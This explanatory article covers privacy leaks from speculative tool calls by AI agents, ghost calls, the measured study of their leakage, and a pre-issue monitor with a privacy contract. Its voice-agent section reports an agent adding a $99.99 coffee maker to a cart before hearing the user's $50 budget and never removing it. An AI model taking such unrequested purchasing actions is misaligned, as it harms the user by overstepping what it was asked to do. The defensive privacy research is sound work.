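# Protecting Sensitive Arguments in Speculative Tool Calls by AI Agents

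## How does an agent send a tool call before deciding to make it?

An AI agent is a large language model that works through a task using outside software, such as a search engine, a calendar or a company's customer database. To use one of these tools, the model writes a *tool call*, a short structured message containing the tool's name and its *arguments*, the values the tool needs, such as search terms or a patient's name. A program around the model, the *runtime*, sends the call to the *provider*, the party that operates the tool, and passes the result back. Some runtimes save time by sending *speculative tool calls*, which the model has not yet asked for but the runtime guesses it soon will. A provider keeps what it receives even when the guess is wrong, so a wrong guess can disclose a private detail without any benefit. A defence against this has to act before the runtime sends the call.

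Sending tool calls early can save time because agents normally wait for their tools to finish before invoking the model again. *TomasuLLM* (2026), which describes a runtime that executes calls out of order, also describes the usual loop. A conventional runtime builds a prompt and invokes the model, which answers with one or more calls. The runtime executes them and adds the results to the conversation before invoking the model again. Each turn therefore takes the model's time plus that of its slowest tool, and the task takes the sum of its turns.

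*Act While Thinking* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools took 60% of several agents' total time in coding tasks, 50% in deep research and 36% in scientific questions. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports shares of 16% to 37% on three other workloads, but some waits were far longer than usual. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the median tool wait was 1.19 seconds, but one in twenty waits lasted 70 seconds or more.

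### Hiding the wait

Suppose a tenant asks an agent what it costs to leave a lease early. The model reasons for six seconds, then calls a tool that takes four seconds to search tenancy law. A fast predictor could have guessed after one second that the model would call for a search. The times are invented, but these systems follow this sequence.

| Second | No speculation | Early call, right guess | Early call, wrong guess |
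|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model starts reasoning | Model and predictor start | Model and predictor start |
| 1 | Model still reasoning | Runtime sends the predicted search | Runtime sends a search the model will not ask for |
| 5 | Model still reasoning | Result arrives; runtime stores it | Result arrives; runtime stores it |
| 6 | Model asks for the search; runtime sends it | Model asks for the same search and gets the stored result at once | Model asks for a different search; runtime sends it |
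| 10 | Result arrives; next turn starts | Next turn has been running for four seconds | Result arrives; next turn starts |

The *overlap window* is the time when a speculative call can run while the agent is still deciding. In this example, it is the five seconds between the early call and the model's own request. A correct guess saves four seconds, while a wrong one doesn't delay the user but does send an unnecessary search.

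*Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (Nichols, Jekel and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version of the procedure. The runtime sends the same prompt to the main model and to a smaller, faster one. As soon as the smaller model returns a call, the runtime starts it and caches a placeholder for the result under that call. When the main model finishes, the runtime looks up the main model's call in the cache. If the call is there, the runtime uses the result, waiting for it if the tool is still running. Otherwise, the runtime makes the main model's call as usual and the early result goes unused. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) likewise allows reuse only on an exact match, so a search with slightly different words counts as a miss.

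The *commit* is the point at which the agent settles on a call as part of its actual plan. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) defines a speculative call as one the runtime issues before the agent has selected the course of action that requires it. If the agent later commits to the call, the call is *promoted*; otherwise it is *abandoned*. An abandoned call that some outside party could observe is a *ghost call*. In the paper's version of the lease question, the agent also looks up free apartments and queries a service for personal-loan rates. The answer uses neither result, so both calls are abandoned, and they are ghost calls because outside providers received them.

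Ghost calls can outnumber useful ones. In Mohammadi and colleagues' prototype, the agent made a median of eight early guesses per task, and on average 82–89% of them became ghost calls. These figures come from a single paper and from tasks its researchers created for the study.

How much time all this saves depends on how often the guess is right. Nichols and colleagues write the average time per turn as

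α · max(G, g + T) + (1 − α) · (G + T)

where G is the main model's time, g the predictor's, T the tool's, and α the share of turns in which the guess matches. With the numbers in the table and a guess that is right half the time, the average turn falls from ten seconds to eight. The formula also sets a ceiling. Speculation one step ahead can hide either the model's time or the tool's time behind the other, never both, so it cannot do better than double the speed. It comes closest when the two are about equal.

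Two older techniques resemble speculative calls. In the first, *parallel calls*, a model returns several calls in one response and the runtime runs them side by side. Many models can do this. The model has already chosen to make all of these calls, so they don't carry the risk of being abandoned that defines a speculative call. Parallel calls help only when one call does not need another's result, which Bai and colleagues found was true of 15–25% of calls in two common benchmarks.

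*Speculative decoding* runs on the model's own server. A small model drafts the next few tokens (word fragments), and the large model checks the draft in a single pass. A wrong draft wastes some computation but doesn't by itself contact any outside service. Nichols and colleagues note that drafts usually run only three to ten tokens ahead, so launching tools from them would save a few milliseconds at most. A useful speculative tool call has to start much earlier, when there is less information for predicting the call.

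### Where the guesses come from

One approach, described in *Speculative Actions* by Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, pairs a slow, authoritative "Actor" with a faster model called the "Speculator". While the real step is pending, the Speculator predicts its outcome, and the runtime launches the call that would follow. When the real outcome arrives, the runtime keeps the matching branch and discards the rest.

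Ye and colleagues' reported time saving of up to 20% comes from chess between two language models, where each call requests the next move. With three guesses per turn, the Speculator included the opponent's actual move 54.7% of the time and the game ran 19.5% faster; with one guess, the figures were 31.3% and 11.8%. The Speculator in that test was the same model as the Actor, set to reason less. In a test with a retail assistant, which is closer to ordinary tool use, the Speculator predicted the shopper's next message and the look-ups it would require. Between 22% and 38% of the predicted calls were correct, but Ye and colleagues don't report the time saved. Since most of the predictions were wrong, the high abandonment rate in *Ghost Tool Calls* is less surprising.

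Predicting several steps ahead can raise the limit on how much time speculation saves. In *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu, Kundu and Beerel, 2026), a small model runs a chain of steps on an isolated copy of the environment. If the main model's next call matches the first step, the runtime accepts the whole chain. The agent finished a set of telecom customer-service tasks with 18.59% less latency than a sequential agent.

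A runtime can also guess the next call without a second model, because agents repeat themselves. PASTE, the system in *Act While Thinking*, mines records of past runs for recurring sequences of calls. In a typical pattern, the agent follows a successful search by fetching the first address in the results, with a probability of 0.9. The pattern doesn't depend on what the search was about, so it carries over from one user to the next. The address is easy to fill in because it appeared word for word in the preceding search's output in 95% of the cases Sui and colleagues examined.

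PASTE then ranks its guesses by likelihood and time saved, relative to the resources they would use, and starts them only on idle capacity. If the agent requests a call that is already running as a guess, the scheduler immediately promotes it and lets it finish. Sui and colleagues report that PASTE reduced average task time by 48.5% against the systems they compared it with, the largest reduction of any system described here. PASTE needs records of past runs to learn from.

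SPORK uses the agent's own unfinished reasoning, without a second model or old records. Just after the main model produces its first token, the runtime forks the generation and forces the copy to write a tool call immediately, while the original continues reasoning. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, the copy named the right tool 98.3% of the time. But it got the arguments exactly right in only 7.6% of cases at the start of the reasoning, 61.0% when the reasoning was 80% complete, and 97.5% at the end.

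A later guess is more accurate but leaves less of the overlap window in which to hide the tool's running time. SPORK sends the call as soon as the copy's confidence reaches a threshold. On GAIA, the median time per question fell from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds, and the 95th percentile fell from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds. Early wrong guesses matter more for privacy than these figures reflect, because names, symptoms and search terms appear in the arguments.

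*Speculate While You Reason* trains an agent to predict its own next tool call. *ETA* (November 2026) cuts the agent's reasoning short, because the remaining reasoning becomes the main delay once the tool's result is ready.

These percentages can't be compared directly because the tasks and baselines differ, and a method that works in one setting may do little in another. In *AOSPEC*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested several methods by replaying recorded runs from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. Speculative Actions reduced the median run time only from 229 to 226 seconds. On these tasks, 17% of calls accounted for 97% of tool time, and a short period of reasoning can overlap with only a small part of a long call. Predicting further ahead allowed more overlap, but the chance of guessing the whole chain of calls correctly fell from 20.9% for one step to 2.4% for three.

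Their own system, AOSpec, predicts some tool results as well as some calls, and focuses on the slow ones. It saved 11.8% of total time with a model that takes 20 milliseconds per token and 32.5% with one that takes 1 millisecond, because tools account for more of the wait when the model is faster. AOSpec runs its early calls in isolated copies of the working environment and excludes effects it cannot isolate. This suits file edits and test runs, but an early query to someone else's search engine has to go to the provider because there is no local copy to run it in.

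### Calls on words the user takes back

Voice agents have another reason to start early, because people take several seconds to say what they want. In *Heartbeat Thinking* (October 2026), Zhang, Fu and colleagues built an agent that calls tools while the user is still speaking. Every half second, the runtime can start a model, the "Thinker", which reads the transcript so far and may request tools. When the user finishes speaking, a "Responder" reads the complete request, uses the finished results that still apply and makes any remaining calls.

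The test used 100 recordings of people who hesitate and correct themselves. On average, the first call that matched the final request went out 4.37 seconds before the speaker finished. Agents that waited for the speaker to finish sent theirs 2.45 to 3.52 seconds afterwards. The final spoken answer began after 4.39 seconds, compared with 8.08 seconds for the fastest of the agents that waited.

In one recording, the user asks for running shoes, and the agent sends that search before the user remembers already owning a pair. The user withdraws the request and asks for hiking boots instead, and the agent sends a second search.

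In 70.6% of the recordings where speakers explicitly changed their request, the agent sent a call that the user's next words made outdated, then sent a corrected one before the speech ended. In another case, the agent went beyond searching and added a $99.99 coffee maker to the cart before it had heard the full $50 budget. The corrected search that followed did not remove the coffee maker.

### Deployed products

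At least one commercial product, Deepgram's voice-agent service, works this way. According to *Speculative replies & turn confirmation*, part of the service's manual, the model starts a reply when the speech recogniser is moderately confident that the user has stopped speaking. The service holds the audio until the recogniser is sure, but by default it dispatches function calls, Deepgram's name for tool calls, as soon as the model writes them.

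If the user keeps talking, the service cancels the calls and discards the reply. The cancellation may come too late for a function on a remote server. In that case, according to the manual, the response goes unused, "but your endpoint ran." Developers had no setting to prevent this until September 2026, when Deepgram's *Hold a function call until the user’s turn is confirmed* introduced one. The setting holds back the functions a developer selects and is off by default.

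Deepgram's service involves less guessing than the research systems. The main model writes the call itself, and the only uncertainty is whether the user has finished speaking. For privacy purposes, the call is still speculative because it is sent before the agent has committed to it. Neither document gives a figure for how often users resume speaking after a call is sent.

The documentation for other products doesn't go this far. LiveKit's *Agent speech and audio* describes a voice framework that also starts the model's reply early by default, but it doesn't mention early tool calls. Qwen's *Prompt Suggestion Implementation Status* lists a finished "speculation engine" for the Qwen Code coding agent. A gate restricts which tools the engine may use, and a temporary layer over the file system captures its edits.

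## What does an early call reveal, and can it be undone?

Mohammadi and colleagues trace the lease question call by call. Within a quarter of a second, the runtime sends three calls:

| Sent after | Query | Recipient | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | "tenant rights lease termination penalty" | Search provider | Promoted |
| 0.15 s | "available apartments near me" | Search provider | Abandoned |
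| 0.25 s | "current personal loan rates" | Loan-rates service | Abandoned |

An agent that waited would have sent the search provider only the query on tenants' rights and sent the loan service nothing. This agent called early, so the search provider can infer that someone with a lease problem is looking for another apartment, and the loan service has a query from someone who may need to borrow. The user never mentioned moving or borrowing. The model guessed that the two extra queries might be useful next, and nothing in them shows that they were guesses.

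A correct guess can disclose something too soon. In a longer version of the example, the runtime looks up registered letters while it is still answering the question about the penalty. The user doesn't ask about posting a tracked letter until the next turn, so the provider receives the runtime's query before the user has raised the subject.

### What speculation adds

Some disclosure would happen anyway, because the agent has to send the calls it really needs. To isolate the rest, Mohammadi and colleagues compare two records. The *issued trace*, S, is the ordered log of every tool call the runtime sends. The *committed trace*, C, is the part of S whose results or side effects the runtime ends up using. An *observer* is any party that can record part of a call. O(S) stands for what a given observer records, and O(C) for what it would have recorded if the runtime had sent only the committed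 calls from the start. The *marginal exposure* is the difference:

Δ = O(S) \ O(C)

The backslash means "everything in the first set that is not in the second". In the lease example, the search provider's Δ contains the apartment search, and the loan service's Δ contains the query about loan rates. The paper's worked example treats providers as one class of observer and puts both queries into a single Δ, which overstates what either company could infer unless the two pool their records.

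Removing the abandoned calls from S does not quite produce O(C), because O(C) describes a run that never happened, and early calls also change timestamps, cache contents and rate-limit counters. For the tenants' rights search, a provider that stores only the query and its destination has the same record whether or not the runtime speculated, but a provider that stores arrival times has a slightly different one. A promoted call can therefore contribute to Δ too, though usually much less than a ghost call does. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026), which analyses programs on processors that run instructions speculatively, makes a similar distinction more simply, by taking one recorded trace and removing the observations from operations that the processor rolled back.

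A call can disclose information through three channels. The *arguments* often explicitly contain the sensitive fact, as the search terms do here. The *destination* can reveal the topic even when the query is empty, as with a request to a hospital's oncology collection. *Metadata* covers everything else about the call, such as the tool's name, the size and timing of the message, and the number of retries.

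Committed calls can leak data through the same channels. In *Shadow Data in Tool Calls*, Shabista, Gupta and Raunak (2026) give the example of a home assistant that is asked about the weather at the user's doctor's office and sends the office's exact coordinates to a weather service. In their preliminary tests of a prototype smart-home agent, most tool calls leaked personal or sensitive context in the request alone. Because an agent that never speculates still leaks, a fair test of speculation has to subtract that leakage.

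The tool provider usually sees all three channels. A network observer, a reader of the runtime's logs, an auditor, and another customer who shares a cache would each see a different subset of them.

### Taking a call back

Mohammadi and colleagues' central proposition is that if sending a ghost call leaves a trace in an observer's records, and the runtime doesn't control those records, no policy that acts only after the commit can remove the trace. Calls that change something are easier to repair. A runtime can hold back a hotel booking until the agent is sure, or cancel it afterwards, but it can't take back a query that someone has already read.

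The proposition follows almost directly from its premise that providers keep records. They do, though often for a limited time. Brave, whose search service Mohammadi and colleagues used in one of their tests, stores queries for up to 90 days under a policy updated on 3 November 2026. Enterprise customers can opt for zero retention, subject to Brave's legal obligations. Google's "Grounding with Google Search" feature derives queries from users' prompts. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google keeps these queries for up to three days, without associating them with a customer. Customers cannot switch off this storage, and Google recommends a separate product to those who need zero retention.

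A short retention period reduces the damage from a later breach or legal demand. But the runtime doesn't control that period, and a court can extend it. OpenAI (2025) reported that, during its litigation with the *New York Times*, a legal order required it to keep consumer ChatGPT and API content indefinitely. That requirement ended on 26 September 2025, but in October OpenAI still held some user data from April to September.

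Data-protection law offers only a partial remedy. Europeans can ask a company to erase their personal data, but the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists exceptions, including processing required by law. Brave also says the queries it receives are not personal data in its hands, because it can tell which customer's account sent a query but not which of that customer's users was behind it. If that is right, an erasure request to Brave would cover little. Even a successful request comes after the provider has processed the query.

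Brave's argument does bear on how much harm a ghost call causes. If thousands of people use an agent through one company account, a stray search for apartments reveals little about any one of them. That protection is much weaker when someone runs an agent on a personal account or the query contains a name.

### Calls that only read

Several designs for speculative calling already include a safety rule, but it guards against unwanted changes, not the disclosure of sensitive arguments. In *Speculative Interaction Agents*, Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026) sort tools by hand into two groups. Tools that only read information may run early, while those that change something wait until the user has finished speaking and the model has stopped revising its plan. The idea comes from computer memory systems, which buffer a speculative write until the processor commits the instruction.

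The rule works well for its purpose. It would have stopped the voice agent from putting a coffee maker in the cart before hearing the full budget. It also delays any disclosure that a write would make, such as the text of an email. But it lets every search and look-up through unchanged. Nichols and colleagues use a similar test, allowing speculation only for tools that use few resources and neither need nor change stored state. They name web search and file access as good candidates, but the two differ greatly in privacy, because a file read can stay on the user's own machine while a web search goes to an outside company.

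Mohammadi and colleagues state in a second proposition that permission to read does not imply privacy, because a read-only ghost call can disclose information through its arguments, destination or metadata.

Common technical standards leave the same gap. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting agents to tools, and a tool's developer can label the tool with a "read-only" hint. In a post on these labels, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains that this hint indicates only whether the tool modifies its environment. If a tool is marked read-only and the agent's software trusts the source, the software may skip asking the user for confirmation. Another hint marks tools that reach outside parties, but the post recommends it mainly as a warning that those tools may return untrusted content. Neither hint covers what a particular query discloses, and they could hardly do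 so, because a developer sets them once for the whole tool while the sensitivity varies from call to call. GitHub and OpenAI have written a proposal for sensitivity labels, but it was still a draft in March 2026.

Web browsers follow an older version of the rule. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* explains that a web request is "safe" if it is not meant to change anything on the server, so browsers can send such requests in advance. "Safe" here means harmless to the server, which may still log the request.

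*DNS Prefetching and Its Privacy Implications* (Krishnan and Monrose, 2010) showed that this kind of speculation can leak a user's searches. Browsers had begun to look up the internet address of every link on a page before the user clicked on any of them. A page of search results triggered a burst of look-ups, so the entries from one search all had the same age in the cache of the server that answered them. Krishnan and Monrose grouped the entries by age, split the site names into words and fed the common words into a search engine's suggestion feature. From names such as steroidsinbaseball.net, they could reconstruct the search "steroids in baseball".

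The researchers ran 50 searches over a day and scored the reconstructions by the share of original words recovered. When the cache was copied every five minutes, the true-positive rate was 85% and the false-positive rate was 3%. With hourly copies, the rates were 72.5% and 14.5%. Every look-up was read-only. The loan query introduced a new topic, but these early look-ups came from a search the user had deliberately made. They exposed its topic to a party that would otherwise have seen much less of it.

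### How the main study measures the leak

The direct measurements of what ghost calls add come from one set of experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues. Their prototype has five tools, for searching the web, a document store, a calendar, a customer database and email. Each task has a hidden sensitive topic from an area such as health, employment, law or personal finance. The attacker, the language model Claude Opus 4.7, receives what the providers saw during the task and must choose the topic from a list. The *recovery rate* is the share of tasks in which it chooses correctly.

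The researchers ran three main tests, each with three repetitions per task. One used 30 tasks with fixed plans, so that the committed calls stayed the same and any extra leakage had to come from the ghost calls. Another gave the same 30 tasks to a real planner, a language model that proposed its own early calls and then chose a plan.

A planner does not propose the same calls every time, so differences between two policies' results might be due to chance. To rule this out in the last test, the researchers recorded one set of early calls for each of 150 tasks and replayed the same set under every policy, so only the treatment of the calls could differ.

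Five of the twelve policies in the comparison matter here. *Unrestricted speculation* sends every predicted call unchanged, and the *no-speculation baseline* sends only committed calls. The *allow-list* checks whether the agent has permission to use the tool. The *read-only rule* comes from Hooper and colleagues. *Late scrubbing* removes sensitive details from the log of calls after the agent commits.

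| Policy | 30 tasks, fixed plans | 30 tasks, real planner | 150 tasks, replayed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted speculation | 0.967 | 0.489 | 0.104 |
| Allow-list | 0.967 | 0.489 | 0.104 |
| Read-only rule | 0.967 | 0.489 | 0.124 |
| Late scrubbing | 0.967 | 0.500 | 0.104 |
| No-speculation baseline | 0.444 | 0.344 | 0.080 |
| Random guess | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.007 |

### Why the gap shrinks

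The evidence that ghost calls leak gets weaker as the set-up gets closer to a working agent. With fixed plans, speculation raises the attacker's success rate from 0.44 to 0.97. With a real planner, the rate rises from 0.34 to 0.49, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. On the 150 replayed tasks, the attacker names the topic in 47 of 450 trials with speculation and 36 of 450 without it. A sign test, which uses only the trials where the two policies led to different outcomes, gives p = 0.052, so a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty if speculation made no difference.

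Part of the drop comes from the scoring. The list of topics grows from 30 to 150, which makes the attacker's task harder under any policy and pushes both rates, and the gap between them, towards zero. The longer list cannot explain the drop between the two 30-task tests, where the list stayed the same length.

The content of the calls seems to be the main reason for that drop. In the fixed-plan test, providers saw about four calls per task with speculation and one without. Over 90 trials, the attacker got 40 correct answers from committed calls alone, and the extra three calls per task added 47. The real planner made about eight guesses per task, but these added only 13 correct answers to the 31 from committed calls. A language model's guesses apparently point to the hidden topic less reliably than those in a plan written for the experiment.

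The number of ghost calls is a poor guide to the size of the leak. The planner abandoned 89% of its early calls on the 150 tasks, the top of the 82–89% range, yet the gap was smaller there. The planner also overestimated how likely its early calls were to be needed. Its average estimate was 39% on the 30 tasks, about twice the share it went on to use, and 35% on the 150 tasks, about three times the share.

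Mohammadi and colleagues offer another explanation for the small gap on the 150 tasks. Unlike the fixed-plan test, they say, the replay does not hold the committed plan constant. This is hard to reconcile with their account of the replay files, which store the committed plan alongside the early calls and feed both to every policy.

The decline is also less regular than it appears from the three main tests. On a separate set of 30 tasks about health, employment and finance, again with a real planner, recovery was 0.256 with unrestricted speculation and 0.067 without speculation. In a run that sent real searches to DuckDuckGo, a smaller attacker model scored 0.389 with unrestricted speculation and 0.300 without. The choice of tasks evidently matters a lot, and no single figure describes how much speculation leaks in general.

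The attacker receives each task's calls already grouped together and always has the correct topic on its list, advantages that a real provider might lack. When it had to name the topic in its own words, its success across all twelve policies fell from 0.33 to 0.13, even with credit for answers close in meaning. But choosing among 150 topics is also hard. When the researchers offered only the true topic and ten unrelated ones, the attacker chose correctly at least 90% of the time under unrestricted speculation. That level of detail may be enough for an insurer or advertiser who wants to know whether a user is ill or looking for work.

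The recovery rate also misses part of the harm in the lease example. It measures whether the attacker identifies the one topic that the researchers assigned to the task. If the committed search already reveals the lease dispute, a ghost query about loans cannot raise the rate, even though it discloses something new about the user's finances. The gap in recovery can therefore be small even when Δ is large.

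Observers can also draw false conclusions. In another test on AgentDojo, a public collection of agent tasks, the attacker could answer that there was no sensitive topic. Under unrestricted speculation, it still named a sensitive topic in about a third of the neutral tasks.

### Three controls that leave the call unchanged

The allow-list, the read-only rule and late scrubbing score almost exactly the same as unrestricted speculation in all three tests. The allow-list permits the apartment search because the agent may use the search tool, and the read-only rule permits it because the search changes nothing. Late scrubbing removes the words "available apartments" from the runtime's copy after the search provider has stored its own.

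This outcome was nearly inevitable because all five tools in the prototype only look things up, so the read-only rule had nothing to block. In the fixed-plan test, providers saw an average of 4.03 calls per task under all three controls, the same as under no control. The experiment confirms that the controls do not affect the channel through which the information leaks. It does not test how they would perform in an agent whose early calls include emails and bookings, where the read-only rule would prevent some disclosures. A much stricter allow-list that barred all outside providers would keep ghost calls from reaching them, but it would also block the committed calls.

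One apparent exception is the read-only rule, which scored 0.124 on the 150 replayed tasks, slightly worse than no defence (p = 0.035). Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that the rule lets through the look-ups that reveal the most about the user's intent. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, because the study compared eleven policies with unrestricted speculation on these tasks, and one of eleven p-values can easily fall below 0.05 by luck. The attacker model's answers also vary somewhat from run to run.

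In the same replay, rewriting the arguments and using a local substitute did lower the recovery rate. Both act at *issue time*, just before the call leaves the trusted system.

### Which part of the call gives the topic away

To find the source of the leak, Mohammadi and colleagues hid parts of each call from the attacker, using nine tasks under unrestricted speculation:

| What the attacker saw | Topics recovered |
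|---|---|
| Everything | 9 of 9 |
| Arguments and tool names | 9 of 9 |
| Destinations and tool names | 5 of 9 |
| Tool names only | 3 of 9 |

The arguments alone were enough to identify every topic. Destinations helped when the arguments were missing, but the difference between five and three tasks is too small to tell how much. Tool names added nothing measurable once the attacker had the rest. When the researchers masked the names on the 30 tasks with a real planner, the recovery rate stayed at 0.489.

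Some of the destination addresses in these tests named the topic, so the attacker might have simply read the topic from them. In that case, the study would have measured a flaw in its own test material. The researchers checked this in two ways, first by replacing every address in one repetition of the 150-task replay with a neutral one. Recovery under unrestricted speculation went from 0.113 to 0.127, a change well within the range of chance.

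They then wrote 30 new tasks in the style of a company's internal systems, where every search goes to the same generic address and only the arguments vary. The attacker identified the topic every time, both under unrestricted speculation and under the allow-list, the read-only rule and late scrubbing. This test was easier because the list of topics was shorter, so the perfect score does not mean that neutral addresses increase leakage. But it does show that hiding the destination does not protect the topic if the arguments still name it.

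## How can a runtime decide what to release before it sends a call?

Since a call's arguments alone can reveal the topic, a defence has to examine them while the runtime can still change or stop the call. Mohammadi and colleagues propose a set of rules for this called a *Speculative Tool Privacy Contract*. It specifies the tools and destinations an agent may use, the most sensitive kind of argument that outside parties may receive, and how likely a call must be to prove useful before the runtime sends it early.

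A program called the *monitor* applies the contract on the path between the agent and its tools. Before the monitor sees a call, a *labeller* marks each argument as public, personal, sensitive or intent-revealing, in rising order of sensitivity. "Intent-revealing" covers values that show what the user is trying to do. The labeller also grades the destination on a scale from public to forbidden. The planner adds its own estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that the agent will commit to the call. From these the monitor chooses one of five outcomes:

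| Outcome | What the runtime does | What the outside provider receives |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Sends the call unchanged | The full call |
| Rewrite | Replaces arguments that are too sensitive with general ones, then sends the call | A vaguer call |
| Local substitute | Gets an answer from a trusted local source | Nothing |
| Defer | Holds the call, and checks it again if the agent commits to it | Nothing before the commit |
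| Block | Refuses the call and records the refusal | Nothing |

### The order of the checks

The monitor works through its checks in a fixed order and stops at the first one that applies. In simplified form:

```
1  tool is not on the contract's list                   -> BLOCK
2  destination is not on the contract's list            -> BLOCK
3  call is speculative and its estimate is too low      -> DEFER
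4  any argument is too sensitive                        -> REWRITE
5  contract wants a substitute for outside destinations -> LOCAL SUBSTITUTE
6  task has used up its budget of sensitive calls       -> DEFER
7  none of the above                                    -> log it and ALLOW
```

Mohammadi and colleagues give an example contract that lists one tool, web search, and two destinations, the search services of Brave and DuckDuckGo. The contract allows personal arguments to be sent, but not sensitive or intent-revealing ones. The threshold in line 3 is 0.7, and the budget in line 6 is five sensitive calls per task.

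The table below applies this contract to the lease question. The paper gives an outcome only for the tenants' rights search. The library search and the estimates for the early calls are invented.

| Call | Estimate | Line that applies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query to the loan-rates service | 0.8 | 1 | Block |
| Early search for apartments | 0.35 | 3 | Defer |
| Early search on tenants' rights | 0.8 | 4 | Rewrite |
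| The same search after the commit | 1.0 | 4 | Rewrite |
| Early search for a library's opening hours | 0.8 | 7 | Allow |

The planner's estimates in the experiments averaged well below 0.7, so this contract would hold most early calls at line 3. The contract also rewrites the tenants' rights search even after the agent has committed to it, because it always bars intent-revealing text from reaching the search provider. The user then gets results for a vaguer question than the one the agent needs to answer. An operator who wants precise results would have to set a looser limit for committed calls.

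The order in which the monitor checks its rules can change what a provider learns. Suppose an operator adds the loan-rates service to the contract and asks for local substitutes, so that no lender learns of a user's interest in borrowing. The planner assigns the loan query high confidence, and the labeller marks it as intent-revealing. The monitor then stops at line 4 and sends the lender a reworded query, without reaching the local-substitute rule in line 5. Even a vague request reveals to the lender that someone is interested in loans. Mohammadi and colleagues send this query to a local substitute in their lease example, but their general procedure can do that only if the labeller gives the query a low label. Checking line 5 before line 4 would fix the problem.

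The budget has a similar flaw. According to the paper's description, the monitor counts each sensitive call it sends, rewritten or not, and defers any after the fifth. In the pseudocode, however, the monitor sends a sensitive call at line 4, before it checks the budget. It would therefore send the sixth sensitive call in rewritten form, like the first five.

### What the guarantee depends on

Mohammadi and colleagues state a soundness theorem for the contract. In plain terms, no speculative call delivers an argument that the contract forbids to an observer that the contract does not authorise. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

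- Every call passes through the monitor before anyone else can read it. Security engineers call this *complete mediation*.
- The labels are correct.
- Each transformation does what it declares, so that a rewritten argument really is less sensitive and a local substitute really is local.

Complete mediation fails if another part of the software copies the call before the monitor checks it, which logging tools can easily do. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, defines a field for the chat history that a model receives, and its sample entry contains a weather call with the argument "Paris". Recording this content is optional, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends storing sensitive production data separately, with its own access controls. But if a developer turns on full recording and streams the records to an outside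 monitoring company, that company may receive the raw early calls whatever the monitor does next.

The company that runs the language model is a larger exception. If the planner is a remote model, the company sees the user's message and the candidate calls before the monitor runs. Mohammadi and colleagues treat this company as trusted and leave the problem to future work.

A runtime can achieve complete mediation for programs that run on the user's own machine. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command shell for agents that runs each command in a sandbox with no direct network connection. All traffic has to go through a proxy, which checks each request before forwarding it. The shell keeps file changes in a temporary layer and checks them when the command ends, because it can still discard them then, whereas it cannot take back a network request.

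A monitor must also stop calls when it breaks down. Under the contract, a missing label or a failed classifier leads to the more private outcome. Commercial software doesn't always work this way. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can attach a script that runs before each tool call and can block the call or redact its inputs. According to its manual, if the script crashes or times out, Claude Code usually makes the call anyway, though recent versions have a setting that blocks it instead.

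The assumption about labels fails when the labeller misses what a query implies. No single word in "available apartments near me" is sensitive, so a labeller could easily mark the search as public. The monitor would then send it unchanged, and the search provider would learn that someone with a lease problem may be moving out.

A transformation can reveal a protected fact even when the monitor and labeller work perfectly. Suppose the runtime shortens "tamoxifen side effects breast cancer" to "tamoxifen side effects" and gives the shorter query a lower label. Anyone who knows that tamoxifen is a breast-cancer drug can infer what was removed. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which describes a system for checking an agent's disclosures, lists three common ways that agents violate privacy. In one of them, as here, the agent leaves out the protected fact but includes enough context for the recipient to deduce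 it.

### How accurate the labels are

Mohammadi and colleagues checked their rule-based labeller against labels from Claude Opus 4.7 on 394 calls. They report the *macro-F1*, a score between 0 and 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms for each label and averages the results across labels. They think the theorem would require a score of at least 0.9.

| What the labeller judges | Exact agreement | Macro-F1 |
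|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the arguments | 31% | 0.10 |
| Sensitivity of the destination | 73% | 0.59 |
| Effect of the call, such as reading or changing data | 81% | 0.45 |

The argument score is so low because the labeller marks every argument as intent-revealing without reading it. Claude spread its labels fairly evenly over the scale, so this constant answer was right in about a third of cases and scored zero on all the other labels.

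This mistake is safe for privacy, because "intent-revealing" is the strictest label. A monitor that relied on it would never release a sensitive argument as harmless, but it would rewrite even the search for a library's opening hours. The paper's rewriting results therefore probably show what happens when a runtime generalises nearly everything. They don't show that software can rewrite only the sensitive queries, which is the main appeal of a contract.

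The errors in labelling destinations can do more harm. The labeller marked addresses containing a scrambled user ID as public, although such an address can still single out one person. It also marked routine document look-ups as personal. When labelling effects, it treated some calls as pure reads, whereas Claude counted the provider's own logging as a change. Claude's labels are also an imperfect standard because no human checked them, but a labeller that ignores its input would do badly against any standard.

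Better labels are possible for the easier task of labelling whole tools rather than individual arguments. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators labelled 80 tools. Their overall agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement on sensitivity was lower, at 0.77. For example, the humans rated a tool that opens web pages as moderately sensitive, while the model rated it low. Because these labels describe whole tools, a search engine would get the same label for a query about loans as for one about lasagne. Mohammadi and colleagues expect that a small trained classifier would close most of the gap for individual arguments, but they have not built one.

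They tested how much wrong labels matter by changing some of the sensitive labels in the 150 replayed tasks, chosen at random, to public, so that the monitor would let those calls through. The attacker this time was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

| Sensitive labels changed to public | Unrestricted speculation | Rewriting | Local substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.122 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| 10% | 0.118 | 0.036 | 0.042 |
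| 20% | 0.116 | 0.058 | 0.078 |

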